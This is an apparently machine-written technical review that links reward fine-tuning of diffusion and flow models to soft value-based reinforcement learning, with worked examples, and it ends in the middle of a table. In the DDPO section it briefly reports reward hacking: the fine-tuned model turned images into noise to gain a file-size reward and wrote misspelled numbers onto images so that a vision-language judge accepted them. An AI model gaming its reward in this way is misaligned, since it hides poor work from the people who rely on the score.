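# Reward Fine-Tuning of Generative Models as Value-Based Reinforcement Learning: The Correspondence and Its Guarantees for Few-Step Samplers

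## What samplers, rewards and value functions are

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs or protein structures, to produce new ones that resemble them. Reward fine-tuning trains the model further so that its outputs score higher on some numerical reward while staying close to what it produced before. Most of the tools for this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that collect reward. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value function, which predicts how much reward a process will collect from its current state onward. Diffusion and flow models, the main kinds used to generate images and video, build each output through a series of half-finished versions, so a value function can predict the reward that a half-finished image will lead to.

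### From noise to a finished sample

A diffusion or flow model begins with random noise and turns it gradually into a sample. Write t = 0 for pure noise, t = 1 for the finished sample and x_t for the intermediate state between them (papers differ on which way the clock runs). In the simplest design, known as flow matching, training mixes a draw of noise x_0 with a training example x_1 to give x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1. A network then learns to predict the direction x_1 − x_0 from the mixture alone. Many pairs could have produced the same mixture, so the best prediction under squared error is the average direction,

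b_t(x) = E[x_1 − x_0 | x_t = x],

which is the instantaneous velocity at x. To generate, the sampler draws new noise and follows the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dx_t/dt = b_t(x_t). In practice it takes small steps, x_{t+h} = x_t + h b_t(x_t), and pays for one evaluation of the network at each. Diffusion models arrive at the same place from the other end. They add noise to data little by little and train a network to undo the damage, and a linear conversion turns their predictions into a velocity.

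Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. The data are two points, −1 and +1, equally likely, and the noise is a standard Gaussian. The velocity is then

b_t(x) = (m_t(x) − x)/(1 − t), with m_t(x) = tanh(tx/(1 − t)²),

where m_t(x) is the average of the endpoints compatible with x. At t = 0 the state carries no information about the endpoint, m_0 is zero, and every path sets off towards the middle. Later the paths bend away to one side or the other. Paths of an ODE cannot cross, so every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1.

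The same network supports a second way of sampling, with fresh noise at every step. The sampler now follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE),

dX_t = [b_t(X_t) + ε_t ∇log p_t(X_t)] dt + √(2ε_t) dW_t,

where p_t is the density of intermediate states at time t, W_t is Brownian motion (the continuous-time form of adding independent noise) and ε_t ≥ 0 sets the amount. The noise spreads the states out, and the extra term pushes them back towards denser regions by exactly the compensating amount. As a result the distribution of x_t at each time is the same for every choice of ε_t, including zero, which gives back the ODE. The gradient ∇log p_t, known as the score, needs no second network when the starting noise is Gaussian, because a linear formula recovers it from b_t.

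The noise does change how an intermediate state relates to its endpoint. Take x = 0.1 at t = 0.5 in the two-point example. The ODE always carries this state to +1, but only about 60 per cent of the noise–data pairs whose mixture at t = 0.5 equals 0.1 end at +1. This 60–40 split is the posterior over endpoints, the distribution of finished samples given the intermediate state. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* that an SDE with an arbitrary ε_t need not reproduce this posterior, even though its distributions p_t are correct. They use the schedule that does reproduce it, which is also memoryless, meaning that the finished sample is independent of the starting noise.

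### Flow maps and few-step samplers

Following the ODE usually takes tens to hundreds of network evaluations per sample (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *WTF?!*). That is too slow for some interactive uses, and it is a bigger problem in reward fine-tuning, where most methods repeatedly generate complete samples to score them.

Taking larger steps with the same velocity does not work well, because the paths curve. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, stress that this happens even when every training mixture lies on a straight line, and that a perfect network would not straighten the paths, since the curvature comes from averaging over the lines. In the two-point example, the velocity at t = 0 is −x, so a single step of length one takes every starting point x to x − x = 0, midway between the two data points, where there are no data.

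A flow map replaces the small steps with jumps. Boffi, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2024), in *Flow map matching with stochastic interpolants*, define it for any two times s and t as the map with X_{s,t}(x_s) = x_t for every path of the ODE. In the example, X_{0,1} simply returns the sign of its input. Jumps obey a composition rule,

X_{s,t} = X_{u,t} ∘ X_{s,u},

so a jump from s to t lands where two jumps through u would land. One network can therefore produce a sample in a single evaluation, x_1 = X_{0,1}(x_0), or in two by way of t = 0.5, and the user can settle the number after training. With an exact map the number would make no difference. Learned maps have errors, and extra jumps can buy accuracy. On two sets of small images, Boffi and colleagues matched the quality of flow matching in a tenth to a twentieth of the generation time.

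Many flow-map networks represent the jump by its average velocity,

v_{s,t}(x) = (X_{s,t}(x) − x)/(t − s).

The instantaneous velocity is the slope of the path at a point, and the average velocity is the slope of the chord between two points. They agree when s = t but can differ greatly over longer intervals. In the two-point example, the path from x_0 = 0.25 starts with slope −0.25, while the chord to its endpoint has slope +0.75.

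Computing the chord directly would mean simulating the path during training. Geng and colleagues avoid this in their MeanFlow model. They note that (t − s)v_{s,t}(x_s) equals the integral of the instantaneous velocity from s to t, and they differentiate both sides along the path. With noise at t = 0, the result reads

v_{s,t}(x_s) = b_s(x_s) + (t − s) (d/ds) v_{s,t}(x_s).

The right-hand side involves only the velocity at the current point and a derivative of the network, so training doesn't require simulating a path. MeanFlow reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 3.43 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with one network evaluation per image. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Mirafzali and Marinescu list later one-step results of 1.72 for an improved MeanFlow and 1.29 for a method that trains a one-step generator in a different way.

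Some few-step samplers add new noise between steps. A consistency model, for example, learns only the jump from any time to the end. To take several steps with one, the sampler predicts the endpoint, mixes the prediction with new noise to make an intermediate state at a later time, and predicts again, as *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026) describes. An intermediate state in a few-step sampler can therefore lead to one possible outcome or many, depending on the sampler.

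### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward and a new state s′. The policy π(a|s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and may be random. The return is the total reward from some step onward, often with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines two kinds of value. The state value V_π(s) is the expected return from s when the agent follows the policy throughout. The action value Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from s when the agent first takes action a, regardless of the policy, and then follows the policy.

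For a sampler, the reward arrives once, at the end, so the return is r(x_1). The value of a half-finished sample is defined only once we specify how the sampler will continue. Suppose that in the two-point example the reward is 1 for +1 and 0 for −1. With the same network and reward, the state x = 0.1 at half time has value 1 under the ODE and about 0.6 under the memoryless SDE.

Values of successive states constrain one another. Under the best possible policy, and leaving out the discount, they satisfy the Bellman equation,

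V(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + E[V(s′)] },

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward. (A KL penalty turns the maximum into a smoother average, which gives the soft Bellman equation.) Value-based methods exploit this rule. In Q-learning the agent acts, observes a reward and a next state, and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards that reward plus the highest Q available in the next state. The policy needs no training of its own, because in each state the agent picks the action with the highest Q. Knowing V alone would not be enough for that, unless the agent also knew where each action leads.

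Policy-gradient methods run the policy, measure the returns, and adjust the policy's parameters directly so that choices followed by high returns become more probable. This works with continuous actions, where finding the action with the highest Q can be a hard search. Murphy adds that policy gradients provably reach a local optimum for many common types of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge once a neural network approximates Q. However, the gradient estimates vary a great deal from run to run, and learning can be slow.

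The usual remedy for this noise is an actor–critic method, which trains a policy by gradient alongside a critic, a separate network that predicts value. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the observed return gives a less noisy signal, which measures how much better or worse the return was than expected. Murphy still classes such methods as policy-based, although they learn V or Q. This convention is sensible, and it matters for fine-tuning because a method that contains a value network is value-based only if its policy is derived from the values.

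### The reward fine-tuning problem

Let p be the distribution of the base model's outputs and q that of the fine-tuned model. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, mention aesthetic scores for images, docking scores for molecules and stability for proteins as typical rewards. Nobody supplies examples of the improved outputs, only the score. Maximising the average reward and nothing else would allow q to produce its single best-scoring output again and again. When the reward is itself a network trained on limited data, the outputs can also wander into regions where a high score means little. The standard problem therefore includes a penalty for leaving the base model:

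maximise E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when q and p coincide and positive otherwise, and α > 0 sets its weight.

This problem has an explicit solution. Define the reward-tilted distribution

p_r(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α)/Z, with Z = E_p[exp(r(x)/α)],

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = α log(p_r(x)/p(x)) + α log Z. Put this into the objective and p cancels:

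E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q‖p) = α log Z − α KL(q‖p_r).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q = p_r. So the optimum is the reward-tilted distribution, and the best achievable score is α log Z.

With α = 1, tilting the two-point example raises the probability of +1 from 0.5 to e/(1 + e), about 0.73. The objective there is 0.62. Leaving the base model alone scores 0.5, and producing +1 every time scores only 0.31, because the penalty cancels most of the reward. A smaller α favours the reward more strongly, and at α = 0.1 the tilted distribution puts more than 99.9 per cent of its weight on +1. However small α becomes, an output that the base model could never produce keeps probability zero, because tilting only reweights the outputs it can produce. Mammadov and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty for moving samples, mainly for practical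 reasons. Methods that aim at the tilted distribution fine-tune a flow through a substitute SDE, which is slow to simulate and can give noisy estimates. Mammadov and colleagues wanted a method that works on the deterministic flow itself.

Having a formula for p_r is a long way from being able to sample from it. One could draw many outputs from the base model and keep the good ones, but Uehara and colleagues note that this becomes very inefficient when the base model seldom produces them. A fine-tuned sampler has to steer while the sample is still half-finished and nobody has scored it. The natural guide is the expression for the best achievable score, applied to the continuations of a single intermediate state:

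V_t(x) = α log E[exp(r(x_1)/α) | x_t = x].

This is the soft value, where the average is over the base sampler's continuations from x. It approaches the expected reward for large α and the highest reward still reachable from x for small α. In the example, with α = 1 and the memoryless SDE, it is 0.71 at x = 0.1 and t = 0.5, between the expected reward of 0.6 and the maximum of 1. Potaptchik and colleagues regard estimating the soft value's gradient as the bottleneck shared by fine-tuning and steering a model at sampling time.

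The question is whether a method that solves the reward fine-tuning problem learns the value of intermediate states, explicitly or implicitly. Some methods train a network to predict the soft value. Others use a policy gradient or backpropagate the reward's gradient through the sampler, and their equations contain no value function. These methods may still depend on one, if the sampler can reach the optimum only by treating its intermediate states according to their soft values. The objective above does not guarantee this, because it depends only on finished outputs, and many different samplers can share one output distribution. A one-step generator has no intermediate state beyond its starting noise.

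## 2005–2017: a KL penalty makes the Bellman equation linear

If the KL penalty applies at every sampling step, and not only to the finished outputs, the objective also determines what the sampler should do at intermediate states. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning worked out this problem between 2005 and 2017, with robots and video games in mind. They found that the value function determines the best policy, which in turn determines the value function up to a constant.

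### Path-integral control

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, studied a system that drifts and diffuses on its own while a controller pushes it. In a simple case, with a reward only at the end, the state follows

dX_t = [b(X_t, t) + u_t] dt + σ dW_t,

where b is the system's own drift and u_t is the push. The controller maximises

E[ r(X_1) − (α/2σ²) ∫ |u_t|² dt ].

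(Kappen minimises costs, so the paper's cost-to-go J equals −V here.) Let V(x, t) be the best achievable score from state x at time t. In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

−∂V/∂t = max_u { (b + u)·∇V − (α/2σ²)|u|² } + (σ²/2) ΔV.

The maximum is at u = (σ²/α)∇V, so the best push points along the value gradient. Substituting it leaves a term (σ²/2α)|∇V|², which makes the equation non-linear. Such equations are very hard to solve in many dimensions.

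Kappen's step is to write V = α log ψ. The diffusion term then produces −(ασ²/2)|∇ψ|²/ψ², the control term produces the same quantity with a plus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

−∂ψ/∂t = b·∇ψ + (σ²/2) Δψ, with ψ(x, 1) = exp(r(x)/α).

This equation is linear and no longer contains the control. Its solution is an average over the uncontrolled diffusion,

ψ(x, t) = E[exp(r(X_1)/α) | X_t = x],

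and α log ψ is therefore the soft value. One can find the value of the best controlled behaviour without controlling anything, by letting the system run many times and averaging. Kappen also allows costs along the way. Simulated paths then die off at a rate proportional to the cost, and dead paths add nothing to the average.

Kappen illustrates the role of noise with a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or take the longer way around a lake. A sober spider would take the bridge, but the drunken one sways at random and does better to go around. While it is still far from the lake, it should also put off steering left or right, because chance may move it that way without any effort.

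Kappen credits the logarithmic substitution to Schrödinger, and its first use in control theory to Fleming. In several dimensions, the cancellation works only if the noise covariance is proportional to the inverse of the control-cost matrix. This condition penalizes control heavily in directions with little noise and forbids it in directions with none. In generative models, an ODE sampler has no noise after its starting point, so this cost allows no control from then on.

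### Linearly solvable decision problems

*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) derives a linear equation for discrete states. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of selecting from a list of actions. Without control, the system moves from x to x′ with probability p(x′|x). The agent may replace p with any π(x′|x), with a penalty of α KL(π‖p), as long as π gives zero probability to moves that have zero probability under p. This set-up suits a sampler because a sampler chooses only its next state.

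With a reward only at the end, the Bellman equation is

V(x) = max_π { E_π[V(x′)] − α KL(π(·|x)‖p(·|x)) }.

This is the reward fine-tuning objective again, with the value of the next state in place of the reward. The same rearrangement therefore solves it:

V(x) = α log E_p[exp(V(x′)/α)],

π*(x′|x) = p(x′|x) exp((V(x′) − V(x))/α).

The equation for V is the soft Bellman equation. The equation for π* gives the optimal policy, which raises the probability of moves to states worth more than the current one and lowers the others. With Todorov's substitution z(x) = exp(V(x)/α), the soft Bellman equation becomes z(x) = E_p[z(x′)], which is linear in z. If state x has its own reward R(x), the right-hand side is multiplied by exp(R(x)/α).

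For a finished sample, V equals r. Substituting the equation into itself step by step gives exp(V(x)/α) = E_p[exp(r(x_1)/α) | x], the same average over uncontrolled runs that Kappen found. In a later paper, *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) notes that solving the linear problem once takes about as much computation as half a step of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

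The policy formula also gives the probability of a whole path. Multiplying over the steps cancels every intermediate value and leaves

π*(path) = p(path) exp((r(x_1) − V(x_0))/α).

The optimal sampler multiplies the probability of every route to a given output by the same factor. For a fixed starting point x_0, the outputs therefore follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly. (A random starting point can introduce a bias, which work on continuous-time control of diffusion models studied in 2024.) The best score is V(x_0) = α log Z, whether the penalty applies at every step or only to finished outputs. Applying it at every step singles out one sampler among the many that share the tilted distribution.

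Todorov's 2009 paper also links the discrete and continuous problems. Over a short time h, the uncontrolled and controlled diffusions take Gaussian steps with the same covariance and means that differ by hu. The KL divergence between these steps is h|u|²/(2σ²), so Kappen's quadratic control cost is a KL penalty added up over time. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), Theodorou and Todorov derived the connection in 2012 using Girsanov's theorem instead, which relates the probabilities of paths under two drifts.

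Linearity also lets us combine solved problems. If exp(r/α) is a weighted sum of exp(r_1/α) and exp(r_2/α), then exp(V/α) is the same weighted sum of exp(V_1/α) and exp(V_2/α), so we can compute V from V_1 and V_2 without solving the combined problem from scratch. Todorov found linear equations for every standard way of adding up rewards except discounting, which puts a power of z into the equation. Samplers don't need discounting because they run for a fixed time.

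### A two-step sampler

In this example, α = 1. A sampler moves from its starting point to A or B with probability 0.5 each. From A it produces a1 with probability 0.9 or a2 with probability 0.1, and from B it produces b1 or b2 with probability 0.5 each. The reward r is log 11, about 2.40, for a2 and zero for everything else, so exp(r) is 11 for a2 and 1 otherwise.

The soft Bellman equation works backwards from the outputs:

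- At A, exp(V) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.
- At B, exp(V) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.
- At the start, exp(V) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

The optimal policy goes to A with probability 0.5 × 2/1.5 = 2/3. From there it produces a2 with probability 0.1 × 11/2 = 0.55. Overall, a2 appears with probability 2/3 × 0.55 = 0.367, up from 0.05 in the base sampler. Tilting the outputs directly gives the same numbers.

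| Output | Base probability | exp(r) | Tilted probability | Under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45/1.5 = 0.300 | 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.300 |
| a2 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.55/1.5 = 0.367 | 2/3 × 0.55 = 0.367 |
| b1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25/1.5 = 0.167 | 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.167 |
| b2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25/1.5 = 0.167 | 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.167 |

Under the base sampler, the expected reward at A is 0.1 × 2.40 = 0.24. The soft value is higher, log 2 = 0.69, because the sampler can depart from the base model after A. Raising the probability of a2 from 0.1 to 0.55 gives an expected reward of 1.32 and a KL penalty of 0.63, which leaves 0.69.

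A sampler that used A's expected reward as its value would go to A with probability 0.56 instead of the correct 0.67, and it would produce a2 only 31 per cent of the time even if its second step were perfect. At B both kinds of value are zero, since b1 and b2 have the same reward. The two kinds differ only at states whose continuations differ in reward.

### Soft Q-learning

Averaging over uncontrolled runs is simple but wastes samples when good outcomes are rare. Ten runs from A all miss a2 about 35 per cent of the time, and the estimate of V(A) is then zero. Kappen found plain sampling rather inefficient in a test problem with two narrow slits, and proposed drawing paths near good deterministic solutions and reweighting them.

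Todorov's alternative, Z-learning, shifts its estimate of z(x) a little towards exp(R(x)/α) z(x′) each time the uncontrolled system goes from x to x′. It learns the optimal value from uncontrolled behaviour alone, without a model of the system or a search over actions. In Todorov's 2006 experiments on grids with obstacles, it matched Q-learning on a small problem and was clearly faster on a larger one.

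Z-learning assumes that the agent can choose next-state probabilities freely. A robot chooses a motor command, and the physics then determines what happens. This is why general reinforcement learning needs an action value as well. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, use the equations

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da,

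π*(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α),

where γ is the discount. They reward the policy for its entropy, a measure of randomness, and don't penalise its distance from a base model. When the range of actions is bounded, this amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, up to a constant. In a sampler the action is the next state, so with no reward before the end Q(x, x′) is simply V(x′).

Haarnoja and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the first two equations converges to the optimal values if the estimates are bounded, the integral is finite and the updates cover every state and action. In practice, they train a network to predict Q by regression. The target is the observed reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, which they compute with a separate set of target parameters. The data may come from any policy that gives every action a positive probability, but the convergence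 guarantee does not cover a network trained on a limited sample.

A second difficulty is choosing an action, because the policy is proportional to exp(Q/α), which cannot be sampled directly in a continuous space. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore train another network to turn random noise and the current state into an action in a single pass, fitting its distribution to exp(Q/α). Because this network acts as the actor in an actor–critic method, they interpret actor–critic methods with an entropy bonus as approximate Q-learning. The network is also an early one-step generator trained from a value function. In simulations with swimming and walking robots, the method improved exploration, and its policies were a better starting point for learning new skills.

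### Path consistency

Soft Q-learning compares neighbouring states. A check over whole paths comes from taking the logarithm of the path formula:

V(x_0) = r(x_1) − α log(π*(path)/p(path)).

Every path the base sampler can take must give the same number, including paths with zero reward. In the two-step example, the path to a2 gives 2.40 − log(0.367/0.05) = 0.41, and the path to b1 gives 0 − log(0.167/0.25) = 0.41. Both equal log 1.5, the value at the start.

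Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the corresponding rule for rewards with an entropy bonus. In a deterministic environment it reads

V(s) − γV(s′) = R(s, a) − α log π(a|s)

for every state and action, including actions that the best policy rarely takes. They also prove the converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the rule at every state and action, both are optimal. Path consistency learning (PCL) trains a policy network and a value network together to reduce the squared violation of the rule, added up over stretches of several steps. It can use old data as well as new. Extending ordinary Q-learning to several steps in the same way is unsound, because rewards that follow a poor action bear no fixed relation to the highest achievable value. In PCL the log-probability term corrects for whichever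 action the agent took.

The theorem requires α > 0 and a finite set of actions, and the uniqueness proof requires a discount below one. A sampler with a fixed number of steps doesn't need the discount, because its values can be computed backwards from the rewards of finished samples. The requirement that the rule hold everywhere is harder to meet, because a small violation on the training paths doesn't rule out a large one elsewhere. In random environments, squaring a violation measured from a single next state also counts the randomness of that state as error. Samplers don't have this bias, because each action determines the next state.

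Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on a decision tree of depth 20 and on tasks such as copying, reversing and adding strings of symbols. They compared it with A3C, a widely used actor–critic method, and with a deep Q-learning method. PCL and A3C performed similarly on several of the simpler tasks, but PCL was clearly better on the harder addition tasks. Q-learning did worse than PCL on all the tasks. A variant that derives both V and the policy from a single Q network was slightly worse than PCL on the simple tasks and as good or better on the hard ones. With one-step stretches, this variant becomes a form of soft Q-learning. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) shows that similar rules underlie the training losses of GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules piece by piece.

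### Policy gradients as soft Q-learning

PCL still trains on values. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) asked whether a policy-gradient method and a Q-learning method could make the same updates, in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. Their analysis uses a KL penalty towards a reference policy, as reward fine-tuning does.

The one-step case contains the main idea. Let a network q(a) predict the reward of action a, let p be the reference policy, and let the agent follow the policy that would be optimal if q were correct:

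π(a) = p(a) exp((q(a) − v)/α), with v = α log E_p[exp(q(a)/α)].

Rearranging gives q(a) = v + α log(π(a)/p(a)), so the one network supplies both a policy and a value. Q-learning trains it by reducing the squared error L = ½E[(q(a) − r)²]. Substitute the expression for q into the gradient of L and draw the actions from π. Because the average of ∇log π under π is zero, several terms vanish, and the result is

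∇L = −α ∇{E_π[r] − α KL(π‖p)} + (v − E_π[r] + α KL(π‖p)) ∇v.

The term with the minus sign is α times the policy gradient of the penalised reward, so reducing L raises that reward. The other term moves v towards the policy's current penalised reward, which is how a critic learns. A Q-learning update is therefore an actor–critic update in a different form. Schulman and colleagues extend the result to multi-step problems, where the gradient of n-step soft Q-learning equals an n-step policy gradient plus the gradient of a squared value error.

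The equality holds exactly only when the actions are drawn from the current policy π, because otherwise the terms don't vanish. It therefore doesn't cover Q-learning on stored data from older policies. The policy must also be the one that q implies, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts, which actor–critic methods usually leave free. The equality concerns average gradients, so two different estimators can still differ in how noisy they are. On Atari video games, Schulman and colleagues built a Q-learning method that closely followed the learning curve of A3C. They suggest that the equivalence may partly explain why Q-learning can work well even when its predicted values are very inaccurate.

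*A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q learning* (Richemond, 2017) derives the equivalence more quickly through convex duality. Richemond describes the argument as rigorous for one-step problems but heuristic in general.

An equality between gradients describes training as it happens. For the question of whether fine-tuning learns a value function, the end point of training matters more. Schulman and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods with this kind of penalty solve for the optimal Q up to an additive constant. For a sampler, the optimal policy satisfies

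α log(π*(x′|x)/p(x′|x)) = V(x′) − V(x).

A policy-gradient method that reaches the optimum has therefore learned the differences in soft value between neighbouring states, even if it never trained a value network. In the two-step example, the log ratio is log((2/3)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.29 for the move to A and log((1/3)/(1/2)) ≈ −0.41 for the move to B. Their difference is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which equals V(A) − V(B). If training stops before the optimum, the log ratios give only estimates of these differences, and none of the equivalences bounds the error.

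## 2023–2024: generation is treated as a decision process

The results of 2005–2017 cover any process that draws its next state at random, including diffusion samplers. In 2023 two groups independently described image generation in these terms so that they could train text-to-image models on a reward. Neither group needed a value function. Work on GFlowNets established the exact match between value functions and what a generative model learns.

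### Denoising as a series of actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, set up the same decision process:

- The state is the prompt c, the time t and the intermediate state x_t.
- The action is the next intermediate state, x_{t+h}.
- The policy is the sampler's own step, p_θ(x_{t+h}|x_t, c), a Gaussian with a fixed variance and a mean that the network predicts.
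- The next state is simply the action, so the environment adds no randomness.
- The reward is r(x_1, c) after the last step and zero before it.

Treating generation as a decision process lets us compute a policy gradient from the probabilities of single steps, without the probability of the finished image, which is an intractable integral over every path that leads to it. Each step has a Gaussian density whose logarithm is −|x_{t+h} − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)|²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant. This requires σ_t to be positive, because an ODE sampler has no step density to differentiate.

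An alternative at the time was reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole generation as one action. The model generates images and is then trained on them with the ordinary denoising loss, which gives more weight to the high-scoring ones. Black and colleagues point out that the theory behind this weighting holds only very approximately for diffusion models, because the denoising loss is only a bound on the log-likelihood.

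### DDPO

Black and colleagues call their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Its basic gradient is

∇J = E[ r(x_1, c) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t+h}|x_t, c) ],

where the average is over paths from the current sampler. If an image scores well, the update makes all of its 50 denoising steps more probable, whichever of them was responsible. A second version takes several updates from each batch of images. It reweights each step by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips the ratio so that the sampler can't move far at once.

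DDPO learns no value function. It subtracts a running mean of the rewards for each prompt and divides by their standard deviation, which Black and colleagues compare to a value-function baseline. However, each prompt has a single mean, which is the same whether or not a half-finished image is promising.

DDPO also has no KL penalty, so the log ratios between its policy and the base model's don't encode soft values either. Black and colleagues kept the images usable by choosing the last checkpoint before quality visibly declined.

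"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model, on four rewards: small file size after JPEG compression, large file size after JPEG compression, a predicted aesthetic score and agreement with the prompt. For prompt agreement, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the description's similarity to the prompt. On the first three rewards, DDPO clearly beat reward-weighted regression for the same number of reward evaluations. Alternating more often between sampling and training helped the regression up to a point, but it never matched DDPO.

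In the prompt-agreement experiment, the base model never succeeded at some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would have given almost no signal, but the model improved on it by learning from other prompts. Training also exposed flaws in the rewards. When the reward was large file size, the images eventually turned into noise. When the prompt specified a number of animals, the model learned to write something like the number on the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and the vision-language model accepted it.

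### DPOK

Fan and colleagues add a KL penalty. They would like to penalise the divergence between the finished images of the two models, but this requires the intractable integral. So they use an upper bound that requires only single steps:

KL(p_θ(x_1|c)‖p(x_1|c)) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_{t+h}|x_t, c)‖p(x_{t+h}|x_t, c))].

The right-hand side is the per-step penalty from Todorov's decision problem, so DPOK's objective is a soft reinforcement learning objective. The update follows the gradient of this objective only approximately. One part of the penalty's exact gradient reduces the divergence of each step directly, and the other discourages early steps from leading to states where later steps will diverge a lot. Fan and colleagues drop the second part to save computation and find that training works well without it.

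Omitting the second part of the gradient changes where training converges. In the two-step sampler with α = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.32 after A and a later penalty of 0.63, so the soft value is 0.69. Without the second part, the first step gets credit for the full 1.32. If each choice has its own parameters and the gradients are otherwise exact, the sampler then settles on A with probability 0.79 instead of 0.67, and it produces a2 43 per cent of the time instead of 37. Soft values subtract future penalties, so this update doesn't lead to them even when it converges.

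The published runs were probably far from convergence. Fan and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 images. They weighted the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which corresponds to α = 0.001. At that α, tilting multiplies the relative odds of two images by about 22,000 if their rewards differ by 0.01.

Unlike DDPO, DPOK can include a learned value function. Fan and colleagues train a network to predict the expected reward under the current sampler, E[r(x_1, c)|x_t], and subtract this prediction from the reward as a baseline. Subtracting any function of the state leaves the average gradient unchanged and only affects its noise. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", the baseline raised the final score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, from 0.86 to 1.51. The expected reward would be the wrong value for choosing steps, but DPOK doesn't use it to choose them, so it remains a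 policy-gradient method by Murphy's convention.

In the main experiments, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on one prompt at a time. Eight human raters preferred DPOK's images to those from reward-weighted supervised training, for both quality and agreement with the prompt. Without the KL penalty, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. The researchers also trained the model on many prompts at once, this time with the value network. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from one collection and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 from another.

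Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on the four prompts from the single-prompt experiments and got higher scores than DPOK on all of them, without a KL penalty. They also trained one model for all four prompts, used a different learning rate and took DPOK's scores from its paper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. For "four wolves in the park", a separate aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations. Later work, such as *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025), still used the same states, actions and rewards.

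### Objects that can be built in two ways

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/α), a target that does not involve a base model. Training assigns a "flow" to every move between partial objects. The flow into a partial object must equal the flow out of it, and the flow that ends at a finished object x must equal exp(r(x)/α). If the sampler chooses each move with probability proportional to its flow, it produces finished objects with these target probabilities.

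Soft reinforcement learning with a plain entropy bonus gives the wrong distribution here when some objects can be built in more ways than others. Suppose a molecule has two fragments, each of type L or M, and their order doesn't matter. The possible molecules are LL, LM and MM. LL and MM can each be built in one way, but LM can be built in two, starting from either L or M. If all rewards are zero and α = 1, each molecule should appear with probability 1/3. The entropy bonus instead makes the four paths equally likely, so LM appears with probability 1/2.

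The entropy bonus applies to paths, so the entropy-regularised optimum gives the same probability to every path with the same total reward. In general, it therefore produces x with probability proportional to n(x)exp(r(x)/α), where n(x) is the number of paths to x. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the bias with a graph of this shape.

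The repair uses a backward policy P_B(s|s′), which assigns probabilities to the possible predecessors s of each state s′. For LM we can give L and M probability 1/2 each. LL, MM and the single fragments have only one predecessor, so their backward probabilities are 1. Now add α log P_B(s|s′) to the reward for each move. With α = 1, the soft Bellman equation gives:

- At L, exp(V) = 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, where the terms come from LL and LM.
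- At M, exp(V) = 1/2 + 1 = 3/2, where the terms come from LM and MM.
- At the start, exp(V) = 3/2 + 3/2 = 3.

The sampler picks L or M with equal probability. From L, it moves to LL with probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3 and to LM with probability 1/3. From M, it moves to MM with probability 2/3 and to LM with probability 1/3.

| Molecule | Paths | Target | Entropy bonus alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
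| LL | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 |
| LM | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 |
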